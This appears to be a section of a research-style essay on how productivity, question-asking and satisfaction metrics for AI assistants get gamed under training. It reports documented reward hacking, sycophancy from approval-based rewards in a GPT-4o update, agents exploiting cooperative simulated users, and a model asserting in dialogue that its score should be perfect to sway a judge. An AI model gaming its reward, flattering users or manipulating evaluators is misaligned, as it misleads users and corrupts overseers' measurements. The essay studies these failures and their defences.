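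In a study that only observes sessions, a few cases like this add some error to the average. They matter much more once a developer trains on the score. Reinforcement learning samples many replies, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so it could gradually produce an assistant that always guesses. Ranking can have a similar effect without training. A company that tests ten versions and releases the one with the highest productivity score may be choosing the one whose guesses look most convincing.

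A count of repairs can be gamed too. A low count can mean that there were few mistakes or that people didn't notice them. Imai and colleagues found a correlation between few repairs and high productivity, but a correlation measured before training can't show whether training will lead to fewer mistakes or just more unnoticed ones. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

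*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that learned to game its reward while being trained to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward came from a second model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists, which picked the preferred reply in about 78% of test pairs. The reward rose throughout training, but the score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, rose to 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last quarter of training. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and many contained several questions. These habits do no harm in a single reply, but they make a counsellor sound formulaic when repeated throughout a conversation.

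Training on whole conversations didn't prevent this. When the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and received the average reward, the MindEval score again rose and then fell, and some of the same habits appeared.

Nobody at the company had wanted those habits, but training selected them because they raised the reward. A developer can also game a score on purpose. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, one agent's success rate varied by about nine percentage points depending on the choice of simulated customer, so a developer could try several simulators and publish the best result. None of the documented cases below involves a developer who set out to cheat. Better internal tests can help a developer who is unaware of a problem, but a dishonest one will leave those tests out. Stopping deliberate gaming therefore takes an outside evaluator who chooses the simulator and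 keeps the test cases.

### Cheap ways to raise each score

In the table, "documented" means that researchers or developers have seen the behaviour emerge from training on the measure or a closely related reward. "Inferred" means only that the behaviour would raise the score.

| Measure | Cheap way to improve it | Harm | Second measure that exposes it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer turns | finishing early | the user gets half-finished work | share of products the user has to reopen within a week | inferred |
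| Fewer user tokens | guessing silently | the product answers the wrong question | match with a goal the user wrote down beforehand | inferred |
| More questions | asking needless ones | the user wastes time answering | share of complete requests that still get a question | documented for related rewards |
| Fewer repairs | keeping errors out of sight | the user relies on faulty work | detection rate for planted errors | inferred |
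| More agreement, higher satisfaction | flattery | bad ideas go unchallenged | how often the assistant contradicts a user who is wrong | documented |
| Longer sessions, taken as a sign of engagement | prolonging the conversation | the user wastes time | minutes to the first acceptable product | inferred |
| Larger share of output kept | writing too much to check | errors survive | planted errors that users miss in long and short outputs | inferred |

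Hayati and colleagues found that professionals used 65.9% of AI output unchanged. People keep output because it is good or because they haven't read it closely, and a count of what they kept doesn't distinguish between the two. A developer who trained on that count would reward length as well as quality.

### Rewarding what users like

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

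OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that increased sycophancy. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the account doesn't separate the effects, so we can't tell from it how much of the problem came from the ratings.

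OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their responses with those of people using the old one, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

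The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, so it largely measured the same approval that training had just increased. A second measure is little help as a check on the training reward if the same behaviour raises both. The testers' impressions were vaguer than the statistics, but they didn't depend on whether the model had pleased anyone.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help when bad advice eventually hurts users and they realise the advice was to blame, but it would not help in session C if the analyst never learns that the chart was wrong. The later account adds a more useful commitment to the first, that OpenAI will block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests look good.

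### Simulated users who reveal too much

Scores that reward asking questions can give credit for useless ones. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a shopping assistant without special training asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to add something to the cart or to help with something else. It got 78.2% of answers right, slightly less than a version that never asked anything (79.2%), but a score based on the number of questions would rank it higher.

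Rewarding the information that a question brings in is more sensible. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, did this for a small model that decides when a customer-service agent should ask the customer something. Its reward is

R = (1 / L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

where G is a written statement of what the customer wants, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and the answer. P is the probability that the model assigns to the statement, so a question earns a reward if the answer makes the customer's real goal easier to predict. In one example, the customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers using a gift card. Asking how they want to pay raised the average log-probability from −3.26 to −2.62, a reward of about 0.65. Asking them to confirm the exchange they had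 already requested lowered it to −3.32, a reward of −0.05.

Even this reward had a loophole in early experiments. The simulated customer was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of its instructions when asked, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The model soon learned to repeat vague questions like this one, which earned high rewards but failed in harder situations where it needed a specific detail.

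Deng and colleagues fixed this with a stricter simulated customer that answers vague questions with "No, that's all." After training, the model asked an average of 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2. The agent completed 17.8% of tasks with the model's help and 15.4% without it. When a model judge's rating of each question was used as the reward instead, the agent completed only 13.2%. These differences amount to fewer than five tasks in either of the two test sets, so the drop in needless questions is the more convincing result.

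Other studies also suggest judging questions by what they ask for. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that a small model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions about software tasks matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. *InfoPO* (2026) separates questions about a specific missing item, such as an order number, from generic ones such as "Could you tell me more?" Researchers can easily make that distinction from a log, but an assistant could raise its share of specific questions by asking for details it doesn't need.

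An assistant can also adapt to a simulator's habits without asking anything vague. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares two agents that trained with the same model playing the customer. The customer's wording was nearly the same every time for the first agent and varied more for the second. The first agent earned higher rewards during training, but when GPT-4.1 played the customer, that agent's score on shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The second agent's score held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the first's. The first agent's score never fell with the original customer, so a developer who tested only with the training simulator would have missed the problem.

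More realistic simulators help to some extent. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a simulator that had learned realistic user behaviour did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with an ordinary GPT-5.5. But making the user difficult is not enough. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), part of each simulated user's reply failed to reach the agent during training. Agents trained this way served such users no better than agents trained with complete replies. The lost information was often needed for the task, and asking again recovered little of it, so the agents had no good strategy to learn.

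### A simulated user who has to be won over

In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) address the same loophole in tests of chatbots that offer emotional support. They argue that if a simulated user answers everything, a chatbot can score well by asking many questions without making the user willing to talk. Their simulator therefore has a "disclosure gate" with five levels. At the lowest levels, the user shares only surface facts. The user becomes willing to discuss feelings when the chatbot accurately reflects what they have said, and the most painful subjects when it shows sustained understanding. If the chatbot judges or lectures, it drops back a level.

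This simulator plays the user in *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark of such chatbots. To test how much the gate matters, Liu and colleagues trained other versions of the simulator without the notes that explain which facts belong behind which level, and ranked 12 chatbots with each version. Removing the notes moved chatbots by up to three places in the ranking, while rerunning the reference simulator with a different random seed moved them by up to one. No chatbot's score changed detectably, which suggests that some of the 12 were nearly tied.

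The experiment shows that a ranking can depend on details of the simulator's training, but it doesn't show that chatbots that ask many questions rose when the notes were removed. Even without the notes, the simulators largely continued to hold back painful subjects, because they had also learned to do this from example conversations. A direct test would rank the chatbots with a simulator that answers everything and check whether those that rise are the ones that ask the most questions.

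When a general-purpose model played the user from written instructions, the ranking moved by only two places, but every chatbot's score rose by about half a point. A developer could therefore game the score by switching to such a simulator and presenting the increase over an old score as an improvement in the chatbot.

### Rewards that look ahead: CollabLLM

Training on multi-turn rewards can also produce an assistant that people prefer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, started from the observation that a question looks worthless if the score stops at the next message. Their method works as follows:

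1. The assistant drafts a reply to the conversation so far.
2. A simulated user, who has a known goal, continues the conversation with the assistant for a few more turns. A program does this several times, because the conversation could go in different directions.
3. The program scores each continued conversation, and the average becomes the reward for the original reply.
4. Training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

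When the assistant asks what "active" means in a request for a chart, there is no chart yet to reward. Scoring that looks two turns ahead can credit the question for the correct chart that follows. Looking that far ahead gave the best balance between improving results and limiting computation.

The score for a conversation is

reward = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

The task score compares the final product with a reference solution. The tokens are those the user has to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A model judge adds a score between 0 and 1 for qualities such as engagement. Suppose that λ is 0.0002. Leaving out the judge's score, the three sessions would earn:

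| | Session A | Session B | Session C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, judged against the real goal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Tokens | 1,400 | 5,900 | 700 |
| Penalty | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Reward | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.06 |

The silent guess in session C earns little because the scorer has a reference solution that shows what the analyst wanted. If the scorer had no reference solution and gave the chart 0.78, session C would earn 0.64 and session A only 0.52. The reference solution exists only because the researchers set the goal in advance, and the log of a real user's session rarely contains one.

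The cap on the penalty prevents length from outweighing everything else. In this example, it also means an assistant incurs no further penalty for writing more once a conversation passes 5,000 tokens.

Wu and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B in this way. With simulated users, it then solved 13.0% of coding tasks, up from 9.3%, and its accuracy in mathematics rose from 11.0% to 16.5%. It used fewer tokens on both. A judge's rating of its interactivity in document writing rose from 0.46 to 0.92, but this is weak evidence of better collaboration because training had rewarded much the same quality.

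The evidence from people is stronger. In one study, 201 people each wrote a document with the trained model, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and participants took 10.4% less time. The time result is particularly persuasive because the researchers recorded it rather than relying on participants' impressions. But participants rated the quality of their own documents, and because everyone had to complete at least eight turns, the study couldn't show whether the assistant would finish too early.

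The trained model also asked more needless questions. Wu and colleagues gave it a set of questions, some ambiguous and some clear:

| | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

If 80 of every 100 requests are clear, these rates would produce about 7 additional useful questions and 14 additional needless ones. That may be worthwhile when a wrong guess would cause serious problems, but if collaboration is scored by the overall question rate, all 21 count as improvement. One participant in the study complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

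### What the defences cost and miss

Adding a second measure is the easiest defence against gaming when the data are already in the log. But productivity already pairs quality with cost, and session C still scored higher than session A because the judge made the same mistake as the analyst. The second measure has to fail under different conditions from the first. Researchers could ask the analyst to write down a definition of "active" before the session, then compare the chart with it afterwards. This takes a few minutes per session and misses goals that the analyst discovers only while working.

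Some developers add penalties for bad behaviour they have already seen. In *OdysSim* (2026), a model in a role-playing exercise tried to influence the model judge by claiming in the dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect. A detector with a penalty cut the detected rate of these claims from 20–25% to nearly zero. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained on a judge's scores produced long replies and unnecessary clarifying questions, and a reward based on length led to other tricks.

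Baldo and colleagues tried two versions of this defence. First, they used another language model to look for suspicious habits throughout training and add penalties for them. Over the last quarter of training, the MindEval score averaged 3.84 with these penalties and 3.39 without them. The model that wrote the penalties was also the benchmark's judge, which could have biased the result, but scores from a different judge showed a similar gap. In the second version, they retrained the reward model with about 15,000 examples of the habits uncovered by this search. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs hardly changed, and the bad habits that emerged from training with it were mostly new. Penalties require checking every reply during training, and they can target only habits that are visible in the text, which excludes silent guesses because they look like ordinary competent work.

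Planting errors would expose an assistant that lowers its repair count by hiding mistakes, but it takes up participants' time. It can also miss problems like the one in session C, because an analyst who spots a wrong figure might still overlook a wrong definition. Researchers could cover this case by planting an ambiguity. They would give participants a private definition, have them leave it out of their first request, and check which definition the final chart uses. Planted cases are better kept for evaluation, because an assistant trained on them may learn to handle only the kinds of error they contain.

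A week after the session, an expert could compare the chart with what the analyst needed, or researchers could ask whether anyone had to redo it. This would expose session C and work that the assistant finished too early. A small sample is often enough to show that a problem exists. If 10% of sessions contain a serious hidden error, checking 30 random sessions has a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). Measuring the rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 checks, and comparing two assistants takes more. The results also arrive too late to guide most training, and asking users misses errors that nobody has discovered yet.

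Testing an assistant with people who took no part in its training can reveal whether it has adapted only to the simulated user it trained with. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this with 283 participants in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, using a procedure based on the CollabLLM study. One assistant had trained with a model instructed to play the user. Its reward with that simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time. Another assistant had trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, and people preferred it to the untrained one 58.1% of the time.

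The first result shows that a large gain with a simulated user can disappear with people. It doesn't refute CollabLLM, because Suh and colleagues used a smaller model and a reward based only on judges' ratings. Replacing the simulator would not have revealed that the gain disappeared with people. The first assistant still scored 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator, which was new to it, compared with 60.9 for the untrained assistant. Part of that gain probably came from using the same judges, because training had already adapted the assistant to their preferences.

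Each comparison took at least 90 people and still had a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. New people are also as open to flattery as anyone else. The A/B test of GPT-4o used real users, and a new analyst might be as pleased with session C as the first analyst was.

**Keeping measures out of training.** Baldo and colleagues could see the decline because they didn't train on MindEval. They could also have used it to stop the ordinary training at its best point, which would have given a score of 3.69 and about two-thirds of the improvement that the penalties achieved. But a developer who keeps a measure out of training gives up a signal that might have improved the assistant, and can't tell from a falling score what went wrong.

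A reserved measure also becomes less reliable the more a developer uses it to choose between versions, because they select whatever raises the score, including behaviour that doesn't help users. Developers can slow this by checking the measure rarely and replacing the test cases. An outside evaluator can go further by keeping the cases secret and reporting only whether a finished version passes, but the developer then learns less about what to fix.
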